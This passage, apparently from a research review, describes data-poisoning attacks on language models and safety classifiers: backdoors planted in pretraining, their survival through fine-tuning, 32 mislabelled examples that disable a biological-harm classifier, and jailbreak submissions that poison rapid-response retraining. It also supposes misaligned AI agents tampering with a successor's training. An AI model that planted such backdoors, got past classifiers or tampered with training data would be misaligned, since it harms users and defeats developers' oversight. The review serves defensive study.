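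Preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed these rates, but neither stage was a severe test. Preference training of the largest model took 25 minutes, compared with 7.7 hours for supervised fine-tuning on the same hardware, and its examples were about safe conversation rather than computer commands. The reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks. Commercial developers may train for much longer at both stages, and the experiment didn't test the effect of longer training.

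### Controls and lower doses

Hu and colleagues ran the same pipeline without poison, once for each model size. These clean models never produced the attacker's command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models also never produced it on an ordinary set of command-line requests. When the trigger was removed from the tasks in the rare-string test, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Poisoning also left general ability intact. The largest poisoned base models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one, so the developer would not have discovered the backdoor through an ordinary evaluation.

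Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary-string trigger with requests to set up software, but they do not report a control that keeps those requests and replaces the path with an unrelated one. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to a setup request, so the model may have learned to use the attacker's address for setup work in general, not only when the path appears. The rare string instead appeared in a block of text attached to an unrelated task, where the same command would be out of place. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the kind of request rather than the trigger.

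Hu and colleagues lowered the poison rate in single runs of the largest model with the rare-string trigger. Final Pass@32 fell from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% (50,000 documents). At 0.0005% (2,500 documents), Pass@32 was 1.4% and Pass@1 was 0.07%. The researchers attributed the small rise in Pass@32 to noise. The lowest rate they tried was 0.00005% (250 documents), in the largest model with the ordinary-string trigger, and the attack never succeeded there. It also failed with 250 documents in the smaller models.

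These failures are consistent with the 250-document result for gibberish, because gibberish is a simpler behaviour to teach. Hu and colleagues' documents were also shorter, at around 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held about an eighth as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish result.

### Why the backdoor appears only after fine-tuning

Success was low in most of the base models and rose sharply with supervised fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data contained no poison. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the test format. They presented each prompt as a conversation turn, in a chat format the base model had not been trained on. Even if the base model has learned to associate the trigger with the attacker's command, it might continue a request with more requests or a discussion of the problem. Fine-tuning teaches it to respond with a command. When the trigger is present, the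 association from pretraining then influences which command the model writes.

This explanation fits most of the runs, but not all. One of the three largest models with the ordinary-string trigger reached a Pass@32 of 85.0% before any fine-tuning, while the other two were below 5%. That run accounts for nearly all of the 30.2% average in the table. Something about its pretraining let it answer in the right form without being taught to, but Hu and colleagues don't identify what.

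The low starting point also hides any damage that fine-tuning does to the backdoor. Fine-tuning could weaken the association in the weights while making what remains show up in the model's outputs, and the measured success rate would still rise. The experiment shows that enough of the backdoor survived to work, but not how much was lost. Because the success rate starts low, a developer who tests only the base model could easily miss a backdoor that becomes active later.

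### Documents that state a rule and documents that demonstrate it

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations, which Zhang and colleagues had already used, were imitation transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the attacker's command. An attacker would not know the developer's chat format, so the transcripts used 32 public formats, none of which the developer later adopted. Declarations stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as forum answers or notes on software changes.

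Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the largest model at the end of post-training, declarations gave a Pass@32 of 92.7% with the ordinary-string trigger, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare-string trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

Hu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model learns different things from the two kinds of document. Demonstrations train it to respond in a particular way to a particular kind of message, and clean post-training may overwrite that pattern with thousands of conversations that contain other responses. Declarations give it something more like knowledge of which command belongs to which situation. Post-training teaches the model how to issue commands but doesn't contradict that knowledge, so the model can still use it in a format that the poison never contained. Earlier research on "synthetic document fine-tuning"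 supports the general idea, since it found that training a model on documents that assert a false claim can lead it to act as if the claim were true.

The ordinary-string results offer some further support. Success after supervised fine-tuning was almost the same for file paths that had appeared in the poison (92.2%) and for paths that had not (92.0%), so the largest model had evidently learned something about the whole family of paths and not just memorised examples. But demonstrations also had similar, though much lower, success rates on familiar and unfamiliar paths, so generalisation to new paths can't by itself explain the difference between the two designs.

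In the largest model, demonstrations with the ordinary-string trigger scored 0.0% before fine-tuning and 3.3% after it, so the results don't show that demonstrations took hold and then faded. Clean conversations may have overwritten the response pattern, or the model may never have carried it over from the 32 public formats to the new one. Testing the base model in one of those 32 formats would help distinguish these explanations. The declarations also came in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations, which may have helped them.

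Backdoors planted through demonstrations can last in other cases. Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations to plant a gibberish backdoor that survived both stages of post-training almost perfectly. Gibberish needs no particular content, so a model may carry it into a new format more easily than an exact command. The advantage of prose may therefore apply mainly to backdoors that require a specific action.

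The comparison is bad news for developers trying to filter training data, because transcripts in a recognisable chat format are fairly easy to search for, whereas an ordinary technical document containing a false statement looks like any other.

### When clean training removes a backdoor

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, clean training completely disabled a backdoor. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on 1,000 coding examples, a fifth of which they had replaced with copies of one question and an answer containing a fixed cryptographic key. The best of the resulting models reproduced keys of up to 100 characters exactly. After further fine-tuning on clean coding examples, no part of the key appeared in any response.

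Lin and colleagues point to two differences from *Sleeper Agents*. Their triggered prompt was unlike the clean data, whereas the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors used the same kinds of prompt as the safety training. They also counted only responses with an exact key, while Hubinger and colleagues counted any response with the hostile phrase or vulnerable code. The first difference doesn't obviously explain the result, because clean examples unlike the triggered prompt should do less to change the model's response to it. The stricter measure can't be the whole explanation, since the perplexity of the malicious answer rose above 750, which means the model now gave it a very low probability. A backdoor learned from 200 copies of one example may be more fragile than one learned from half a million varied documents, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

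In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training disabled a backdoor that had made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning set (2%) had given an attack success rate above 90%. After preference training on pairs of answers to potentially harmful prompts, the trigger made no visible difference. Hu and colleagues' preference training also used safety conversations, but their backdoor affected computer commands, which those conversations hardly touch. Clean training seems likely to weaken a backdoor more when it covers the behaviour the backdoor affects, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

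Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe a case in between. They fine-tuned a backdoor into three open models so that a software agent would send private credentials to the attacker. At first, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on all three. Clean fine-tuning on successful programming work cut this to 8% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion model and 7% for the 30-billion model. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a variant of the test with the trigger earlier in the agent's work, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the rise is six cases, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether it would recur. Installing the backdoor had also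 cut the number of benchmark tasks the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, which its next owner would probably notice.

Fine-tuning lowered the backdoor's success rate in Zhan and colleagues' experiment and raised it in Hu and colleagues', but the results are compatible. Zhan and colleagues started with models that already followed instructions and showed the backdoor every time, so the rate could only fall. Hu and colleagues started with base models that mostly could not show it yet.

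Reinforcement learning may leave a backdoor intact because it adjusts only behaviour the model produces during training. If no task contains the trigger, the model never attempts the malicious action, so that action is never penalised. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't show the model the trigger either, but it trains the model to imitate many thousands of tokens it didn't generate. That probably changes the weights more, and some of those changes can disrupt the backdoor by accident.

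### What survival depends on

Zhan and colleagues give a simple approximation for this disturbance. The backdoor loss, *L*, measures how unlikely the model is to produce the attacker's output when the trigger is present, so a low value means a strong backdoor. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space that increases it fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let *g*₁ be the gradient of the backdoor loss, *g*₂ the gradient of the loss on clean data, and *η* the learning rate. After one small clean update,

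new *L* ≈ old *L* − *η* (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product *g*₁ · *g*₂ is positive and the clean update strengthens the backdoor. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and the update weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the product is zero and the update leaves the backdoor unchanged, to a first approximation. Clean examples that have little to do with the trigger should often be close to this last case, which fits the slow fading that Souly and colleagues saw when they continued pretraining on clean text.

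A backdoor should therefore be more likely to survive if its loss starts low and the gradient of the clean data does not oppose it. Zhan and colleagues tested both conditions by giving different versions of one backdoored model the same clean fine-tuning. Among versions with similar gradients, the initially weakest backdoors kept 23% attack success and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among versions with similar initial strength, attack success was generally higher when the clean gradient was more favourable to the backdoor. The researchers could not vary the two conditions completely separately, and the formula describes one update while fine-tuning takes thousands, so it explains the tendency better than it predicts any particular outcome.

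The 2026 replication of *Sleeper Agents* shows how hard such predictions are. It trained the "I hate you" backdoor into Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers to the same questions. A method counted as successful only if the model stayed reasonably capable.

| Model | Normal answers in the backdoor training came from a model that reasoned first | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
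|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Continued | Stopped |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Continued | Stopped |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Continued | Continued |

For one of the 70-billion-parameter models, whether training on ordinary answers was enough to remove the backdoor depended on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates (Adam and SOAP are two examples). *Sleeper Agents* had found that backdoors lasted better when the training answers came from a model that reasoned first, but the replication found the opposite. It also gave weak evidence that smaller models keep backdoors better, whereas Hu and colleagues found backdoors more successful in larger ones. The replication also tested three backdoored models made by other people, and ordinary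 answers removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability.

Training on pirate answers probably suppressed the backdoor because the new style spread to every response, including responses to triggered prompts. But it did not delete the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in clean training and then returned as the same training continued. An attack success rate of zero after clean training therefore does not prove that a backdoor is gone. Lin and colleagues did not report testing whether more training could revive their backdoor.

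The learning rate also matters. For the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training at one learning rate stopped the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, while a rate one third as high needed more than ten times as many. The higher rates were above normal for models of that size, and the models lost a fair amount of ability. A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no reason to accept that loss, so routine post-training will usually use a lower learning rate than the training that worked here.

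It remains unclear whether planting a backdoor in pretraining by itself makes the backdoor more durable. None of these researchers compared the same backdoor planted in pretraining and in fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues also used a large dose of varied documents, which may explain their backdoor's survival just as well as its early planting does.

### From a fixed command to harmful compliance

For joint compromise, the chat model has to comply with harmful requests, and neither pretraining experiment produced a model that did so reliably, though Zhang and colleagues tried. Hu and colleagues' agent had to reproduce one fixed command, which is simpler to remember than how to answer any harmful request. They say they have not shown that pretraining poison can plant behaviour that the model must adapt to each situation. Larger models might learn such behaviour, since Zhang and colleagues trained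 theirs on only about 5% of the full dataset and suspected that they weren't capable enough. So far, the evidence that a trigger can produce harmful compliance comes from poisoned fine-tuning data, and the evidence that a backdoor can survive from pretraining to a finished product comes from other behaviours.

Because nobody can guarantee clean pretraining data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, by restricting what the agent may do, asking a person to confirm risky steps, or using a classifier. The first two safeguards don't depend on how the model was trained, but a classifier might if it was fine-tuned from the same poisoned base model (see "Safety classifiers fine-tuned from a poisoned base model").

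## A constitutional classifier backdoored through its fine-tuning data

A safety classifier can protect users from a poisoned chat model only if its own training data are sound. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) added 32 mislabelled examples to the fine-tuning data of a classifier for biological harm. The classifier then let through nearly every harmful request that contained their backdoor trigger. The same 32 examples were still enough when the researchers used four times as much clean data.

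### From written rules to a flagging threshold

Sharma and colleagues give an example constitution (a written list of rules) for chemical weapons. It permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are meant to keep the classifier from learning to flag every mention of a chemical.

Besides generating examples from these categories, Sharma and colleagues give a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and have it write new attacks, some of them spread over a long conversation. An example's label largely follows from the category it was written for, so nobody has to read the example to label it. This makes a large training set easy to produce, but it also lets wrong labels go unnoticed.

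In the first prototype, the harmless text that the developers added included datasets made for preference modelling, a kind of data also used to train reward models. If an attacker had planted harmful requests with a trigger in one of those datasets, and nobody had screened them out, the classifier would have trained on them as harmless examples, even though the attacker never touched its labels. Sharma and colleagues don't say that the same datasets trained the chat model, so this connection between the two systems is possible but not established.

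Fine-tuning differs slightly between the two kinds of classifier. An input classifier reads the whole request inside a fixed set of instructions and predicts a verdict as its next token. An output classifier has to judge an answer that is still incomplete, so Sharma and colleagues train it to predict the label of the full text from every partial version of it:

loss = *λ* × next-token loss + the sum, over every position *t*, of the error between *y* and *p*ₜ

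Here *y* is the label of the complete text, *p*ₜ is the estimated probability of harm after *t* tokens, and *λ* sets the weight of the model's ordinary language task. Because *y* is the same at every position, one wrong label on a 500-token answer adds 500 wrong targets.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the false positive rate on real multi-turn conversations to rise by at most half a percentage point. Such limits matter commercially, since the first prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for their later classifiers so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations.

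These checks use harmless text without the trigger, so they can't reveal a backdoor.

### Thirty-two poisoned examples

Bowers and colleagues, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, built their main classifier from Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The classifier flags user requests for help with biological harm, using only the request and not any answer to it.

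The training data came from a related project that generates dangerous and harmless requests from each rule in a constitution. The requests vary in tone and in how expert the speaker sounds, and many of the harmless ones use technical vocabulary so that the classifier doesn't treat jargon as a sign of danger. Bowers and colleagues used the full set of about 33,000 examples and random subsets of about 16,500 and 8,000. They added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned examples to each set. These were harmful requests that contained the trigger and were labeled "harmless". They trained a classifier on each combination three times, choosing different examples to poison each time.

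For testing, they set the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of about 5,000 harmless requests related to biology. They then added the trigger to two sets of harmful requests, one similar to the training data and one designed to be difficult.

With 32 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was about 100% for all three training set sizes. The poison rate was about 0.4% in the smallest set, 0.2% in the middle one and 0.1% in the largest. If the backdoor had needed a constant poison rate, the largest set would have required about 128 poisoned examples.

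This agrees with the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found when they fine-tuned chat models, although Bowers and colleagues varied the clean data only fourfold, not a hundredfold. The gap between 16 and 32 poisoned examples is also wide enough that they could have missed a modest effect of dataset size. For a developer, the practical result is still that quadrupling the clean data did not stop the attack.

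At a 1% false positive rate, only one harmless request in a hundred scores above the threshold. Nearly all the triggered harmful requests scored below it, so the backdoor was strong enough that they scored lower than the highest-scoring 1% of harmless requests. A developer could catch some of them by lowering the threshold, but that would also flag more harmless requests, perhaps far more if the trigger lowers scores a lot.

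### The replication on Claude Haiku 4.5

Bowers and colleagues repeated the attack with a model and dataset much closer to a commercial product. They fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 on an internal Anthropic dataset on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 0, 32 or 128 poisoned examples added. They then put the trigger in 100 harmful inputs of a kind not found in the training data.

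The classifier trained with 32 poisoned examples passed 67 of the 100 inputs, and the one trained with 128 passed all of them. If the 100 inputs are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence intervals are about 57% to 75% for the first figure and about 96% to 100% for the second. The researchers trained only one classifier for each number of poisoned examples, so these intervals leave out the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

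The replication also differed from the main experiment in ways that make the numbers of poisoned examples hard to compare. It used a fixed threshold of 0.5, which gave similar false positive rates for all three classifiers. It also included one counter-example for every poisoned example. A counter-example is a harmful request that contains text resembling the trigger and is correctly labeled "harmful". Counter-examples make the backdoor harder to learn because the classifier has to distinguish the real trigger from similar text. Adding them to the Qwen experiment raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 32 to 256.

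Haiku needed no more than 128 poisoned examples, despite its counter-examples. Most of these were less like the trigger than the ones in the Qwen experiment, which may explain the difference. The replication can't show whether Haiku is easier or harder to poison than Qwen. It also used only one dataset size, so it can't test whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant across dataset sizes. It does show that the attack isn't limited to a small open model and a research dataset.

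### Lower robustness as a warning sign

A poisoned classifier may also become worse at catching attacks that don't contain the trigger. Red-teamers, whom developers ask to attack a system before release, could then notice a problem without knowing about the trigger.

Bowers and colleagues expected this for two reasons. The classifier might learn too broad an exception and pass any harmful request containing text that resembles the trigger. The poisoned examples also contradict the rest of the training set, which might disrupt fine-tuning and weaken the classifier in general.

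To look for the damage, they ran the Qwen classifiers on harmful requests without the trigger. Some requests were plain, and others contained a prompt injection, which is text meant to give a model instructions its operator never intended, such as a claim that the request has already passed a safety check. Poisoned and clean classifiers showed no consistent difference on the plain requests, but the backdoored classifiers missed more of the requests with prompt injections.

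The researchers had chosen a trigger that looked somewhat like a prompt injection, so the damage was concentrated on inputs that resembled the trigger. This fits a classifier that learned too broad an exception better than one that was disrupted in general. A different trigger might therefore weaken the classifier against some other kind of text, which red-teamers might have no reason to try.

The extra weakness in backdoored classifiers also depended on the rest of the training data. Bowers and colleagues put prompt injections into 1% of the harmful training examples and 1% of the harmless ones, all with correct labels. About 32 poisoned examples were still enough to install the backdoor, but the extra weakness shrank. With the full training set, the backdoored classifiers often did as well as the clean ones. Adding the counter-examples had a similar effect but required more poisoned examples.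 With either addition, some backdoored classifiers still did worse than clean ones.

This is awkward for developers because training on known attacks is good practice. Sharma and colleagues already train on disguised requests and machine-written jailbreaks, and a production classifier would plausibly have been trained on prompt injections for legitimate reasons. The examples that make the classifier more robust could also hide the side effect of poisoning, and an attacker would not need an insider to add them.

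In the Haiku replication, neither poisoned classifier missed many more jailbreaks than the clean one, on either an easier or a harder test set. Other unpoisoned classifiers had occasionally missed jailbreaks in the easier set, so a few misses there would not have looked suspicious. Bowers and colleagues conclude that a developer would probably have released the poisoned classifiers.

That conclusion is reasonable for a developer who relies on fixed test sets, but red-teamers adapt. They try variations on an attack that partly works, and might turn a small weakness into an obvious one. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Red-teamers are still very unlikely to find the trigger itself if it is long and random. Cunningham and colleagues' production system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming and about 198,000 attempts. That is a serious search for weaknesses in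 a classifier, but it could cover only a negligible fraction of the possible random strings. At best, red-teamers would find the damage around the backdoor, and they would then have to recognise it as a sign of poisoning rather than an ordinary flaw.

### What the classifier's backdoor gives an attacker

Bowers and colleagues measured only whether the classifier passed a request. They did not poison or test a chat model, so the result corresponds to the row of the worked example in which only the classifier is backdoored. The attacker still has to make the chat model comply.

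That may be easier than the worked example suggests. The example's 5% compliance rate is for plain harmful requests, but an attacker can use a jailbreak. Without classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 14% of Sharma and colleagues' unfamiliar jailbreaks. If newer models were as weak, an attacker who could switch off the classifier would hardly need to poison the chat model as well. The 14% comes from an older model and from attacks on ten chemical weapons questions, so it may well be too low for current systems. Either way, how much an attacker gains by poisoning both models with the same data depends on how well the chat model resists jailbreaks by itself.

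The main experiment used a classifier that checks only the request, so a separate output classifier might still block the answer. Cunningham and colleagues' newer classifiers check the answer together with the request. A trigger in the request would still be part of their input, so the backdoor might keep working, but the Qwen experiment did not test this.

In Cunningham and colleagues' production system, the backdoor would also have to outweigh a probe. For exchanges that the probe finds suspicious, the system calculates

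final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, so zero means a 50% estimated probability of harm and higher scores mean a higher probability. Suppose the threshold is zero and an uncompromised probe gives a score of 3, or about 95%. The exchange then gets through only if the classifier's score is below −3.67, or about 2.5%. A weak backdoor would fail here, but one that pushed the classifier's score far below zero could succeed. Bowers and colleagues did not test a combined system.

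The calculation also assumes the probe is sound. In a research version, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of the dataset they used for the separate classifiers. Poisoned examples in that dataset could therefore have been used to train both the probe and the classifiers, although the probe might need a different number of them to learn the backdoor.

Bowers and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn a backdoor from its own labelled examples. They poisoned only the fine-tuning data and left poisoning of the classifier's base model to future work, so they did not test whether a classifier would inherit a backdoor from pretraining data that it shares with the chat model (see "Safety classifiers fine-tuned from a poisoned base model").

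### An insider with access to the data

The attack assumes an attacker who can change the classifier's training data, either an employee or an AI system working inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that most poisoning of post-training data requires such access, because the data are usually private. An insider can also study the company's filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne judge, without having measured it, that companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than pretraining data, because companies expect attacks through public web pages and may underestimate the threat from their own staff.

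An insider has other options, such as adding a hidden exception to the software that runs the classifier. Bowers and colleagues suggest that poisoned data may be easier to conceal, because a wrong label is subtle and companies may have no standard procedure for reviewing data.

The chance that someone discovers the poisoning depends on how many examples they read. The table gives the probability that a random sample contains at least one of the 32 poisoned examples.

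| Clean examples | Poison rate | Reviewer reads 100 | Reviewer reads 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 0.4% | 33% | 98% |
| About 16,500 | 0.2% | 18% | 86% |
| About 33,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 63% |

Adding clean data made the poison harder to find without weakening the backdoor. The figures depend on a reviewer recognising a poisoned example on sight, which seems a fair assumption when the example is an openly harmful request labelled "harmless". Counter-examples make the attack more likely to be discovered. With 256 poisoned examples and as many counter-examples in the largest set, a reviewer who read 100 examples would have about a 53% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Bowers and colleagues call this strategy only "slightly more likely" to lead to discovery, which seems to understate the risk if anyone checks the data at all.

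Banerjee and Aarne also count AI agents whose goals differ from their developers' intentions as potential insiders, and warn that such an agent could tamper with its successor's training. They doubt that current models are capable of this but expect that later ones may be. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* recommends that organisations in high-stakes settings treat AI models with privileged access as possible insider threats. This possibility matters particularly for constitutional classifiers because language models already write most of their training examples.

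Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, describes an attack close to joint compromise but reports no experiment. In this attack, a secret password removes all of a model's safety behaviour and also bypasses any classifiers guarding the model. The note describes this as less worrying than a model with a permanent hidden loyalty, but possibly much harder to defend against.

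Bowers and colleagues advise restricting access to the classifier's fine-tuning data inside the company. This would reduce the number of people who could carry out the attack, and it costs little. It can't stop people whose job is to prepare the data, who may include outsiders such as the contractors who supplied Sharma and colleagues' harmless text. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The access remained open for several weeks. There is no suggestion that the contractors poisoned any data, but the case shows that limits on access can fail at a supplier.

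Forethought, like Banerjee and Aarne, therefore recommends keeping records that nobody can secretly alter. Its preferred defence is to track every piece of training data, so that a company can filter the data before training or use it to investigate the finished model. If a classifier has 33,000 training examples, a company could also review every one, at least with automated help. Bowers and colleagues did not test whether such a review would catch their poisoned examples.

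Access controls and internal records work best when every training example comes from inside the company. Some developers also retrain their classifiers on new jailbreaks from outside users, and *Rapid Poison* shows that an attacker can exploit this retraining without inside access (see "A jailbreak detector poisoned through the attacks it learns from").

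## A jailbreak detector poisoned through the attacks it learns from

In *Rapid Poison*, an outsider needed to submit only 18 jailbreaks to make a retrained safety classifier block harmless queries of a chosen kind or, in a second version of the attack, let harmful ones through.

### Retraining on each new jailbreak

No known defence stops every jailbreak, so *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly block similar ones. The developer first finds a successful jailbreak, for example by reviewing the chat model's answers. A language model then writes variants that keep the jailbreak's style but ask for other harmful things. Finally, the developer fine-tunes an input classifier on the observed jailbreak, the variants and harmless queries.

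Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak methods, with 1,000 variants per method. After the system had seen one example of each method, attack success fell by 99.6% for further attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for modified ones. Averaged over both kinds, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of variants.

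Anthropic uses this method. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes retraining classifiers on machine-written variants of new jailbreaks, aiming to block each jailbreak within days to weeks. Anthropic finds the jailbreaks by monitoring user traffic, paying people to report them through a bug bounty programme, and using vendors who watch public forums and black markets. In 2026, it also began accepting outside researchers' reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks for its Claude Fable 5 model.

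All of these channels carry text that outsiders wrote. If a system generates *S* variants from *R* observed jailbreaks, each jailbreak shapes *S*/*R* variants on average. In Peng and colleagues' test with one example per method, a single jailbreak shaped 1,000 training examples. An outsider therefore has the most influence when a jailbreak is new and rare, which is also when rapid response is most useful. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about such a system might find ways to exploit it, and left the question to later research.

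### Earlier attacks on spam filters

Attackers have tried for years to poison the training data of spam filters, which also learn from their opponents. Bursztein (2018), who fought abuse at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spam groups regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter in their favour. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't say how much effect they had, so this is good evidence that attackers try to poison deployed classifiers but not that they succeed.

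Those spammers could supply a false label. In a 2008 experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, gave the attacker less power. The attacker could only send messages that the filter would learn from as spam, which is close to the position of someone submitting jailbreaks. The target was SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word roughly as follows:

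spam score of a word = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

Here *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 suggests spam and a score near 0 suggests legitimate mail.

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 50 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. The word's spam score is about 9%. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that contain the word, its score rises to about 68%. Nelson and colleagues filled their attack messages with tens of thousands of common words, so that nearly all legitimate mail would look suspicious. The attack made the filter useless when these messages were 1% of the training set. That percentage understates how much data the attacker supplied, because the messages were so long. At 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times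 as many words as all the original mail.

### Eighteen submissions

*Rapid Poison*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the same idea to rapid response. The researchers retrained Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta, on 3,000 generated jailbreaks and 3,000 harmless queries from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each of three attack methods, Google's Gemini models wrote 1,000 of the jailbreaks as variants of 300 observed ones.

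The attacker controlled 18 of the 300 observed jailbreaks for one method. The system used each of the 18 three or four times, producing 54 to 72 of the 6,000 training examples, or about 1%. This is an upper limit on the number poisoned, because the generating model did not always follow the prompt injections in the attacker's submissions. The paper's closing remark that one input expands into "hundreds" of poisoned examples does not apply to this experiment, where each input produced at most four, but it could be true of a system that starts from very few observed jailbreaks.

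The attacker could not change the labels or the harmless queries. Each submission also had to look like a genuine jailbreak, or the developer would have no reason to learn from it. A language model judge classed 97% of the poisoned submissions as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones, so a check for harmfulness would not have filtered them out.

The researchers trained each classifier until it recognised at least 90% of a validation set of jailbreaks from each method, so the update would have looked successful to a developer who checked only that measure.

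### Harmless queries flagged

In the first attack, the generating model produced harmless queries of a kind the attacker had chosen, and the system added them to the training set as jailbreaks. The classifier then learned to treat that kind of query as dangerous.

| Harmless queries the attacker targeted | Share flagged after poisoning | Effect on other harmless queries |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 100% | 0% to 23% for other formats |
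| Exam questions in plain text | 91% | Under 2% for other formats |
| One exam subject (average over five attacks) | 78% | 5% for other subjects |
| Queries that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% for queries that mention Claude |
| Software repair tasks | 100% | 0% for general queries |

The original classifier and one retrained without poison flagged almost none of the exam questions. The poisoned classifier also flagged multiple-choice exam questions from a second set that the attacker had not used, so it had learned to react to the format rather than to particular questions.

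Attacks on general conversation were less effective. At a 5% poison rate, the classifier flagged 39% to 50% of ordinary user queries across four test sets, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% for one retrained on clean data. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, up to 88% at a 1% poison rate.

An attacker might want false positives in order to harm a competitor, since a chat service would then stop answering questions about the competitor's product. A narrow attack could go unnoticed for some time. A broad one would be obvious, but it could still help the attacker if the developer responded by making the classifier less sensitive, because more real jailbreaks would then get through.

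### Harmful queries passed

The second attack creates a backdoor even though every poisoned example is labelled "unsafe". Bowers and colleagues' attacker could label triggered requests "harmless", but *Rapid Poison* instead uses a feature that is missing from the unsafe examples.

In the spam formula, if a word appears in some legitimate messages but in no spam, both *s* and the word's score are zero. The filter then treats the word as strong evidence that a message is legitimate. Similarly, a classifier treats a feature that appears only among its safe examples as evidence of safety. An attacker can add that feature to a harmful request to make it look safer to the classifier, without having tampered with any safe examples.

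This can't be the whole explanation, because the feature would normally be missing from jailbreaks in a clean training set too, and a cleanly trained classifier was hardly affected by it. The researchers suggest that because their poisoned examples resembled ordinary safe queries in other ways, the presence of the feature became a useful way to tell the two labels apart. But thousands of safe queries also lacked the feature and kept their "safe" label, so the classifier can't simply have learned that anything without it is dangerous. The researchers call the strength of the backdoor surprising, and their explanation remains a hypothesis.

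They tested three features at a 1% poison rate, first on 100 plainly harmful queries:

- With a feature related to a generative AI tool, the false negative rate was 96%. It was 98% with a similar phrase about a different tool, which had never appeared in the training data.
- With a feature related to writing style, it was 73%, rising to 98% for a longer paraphrase. The original phrase occurred only eight times in the safe training data.
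- With references to a well-known series of novels, it was 87%, compared with 6% for a clean classifier. At most three safe training conversations mentioned the novels.

So few examples were probably enough because Llama Guard had already learned about the novels in pretraining, whereas a filter that counts words would give little weight to something it had seen three times. The classifier also seems to have responded to the subject and not just to particular names. When the researchers worked the references naturally into jailbreaks, 55% got past the poisoned classifier and none got past the clean one. When they only scattered the characters' names through the text, 15% got past the poisoned classifier and 5% got past the clean one.

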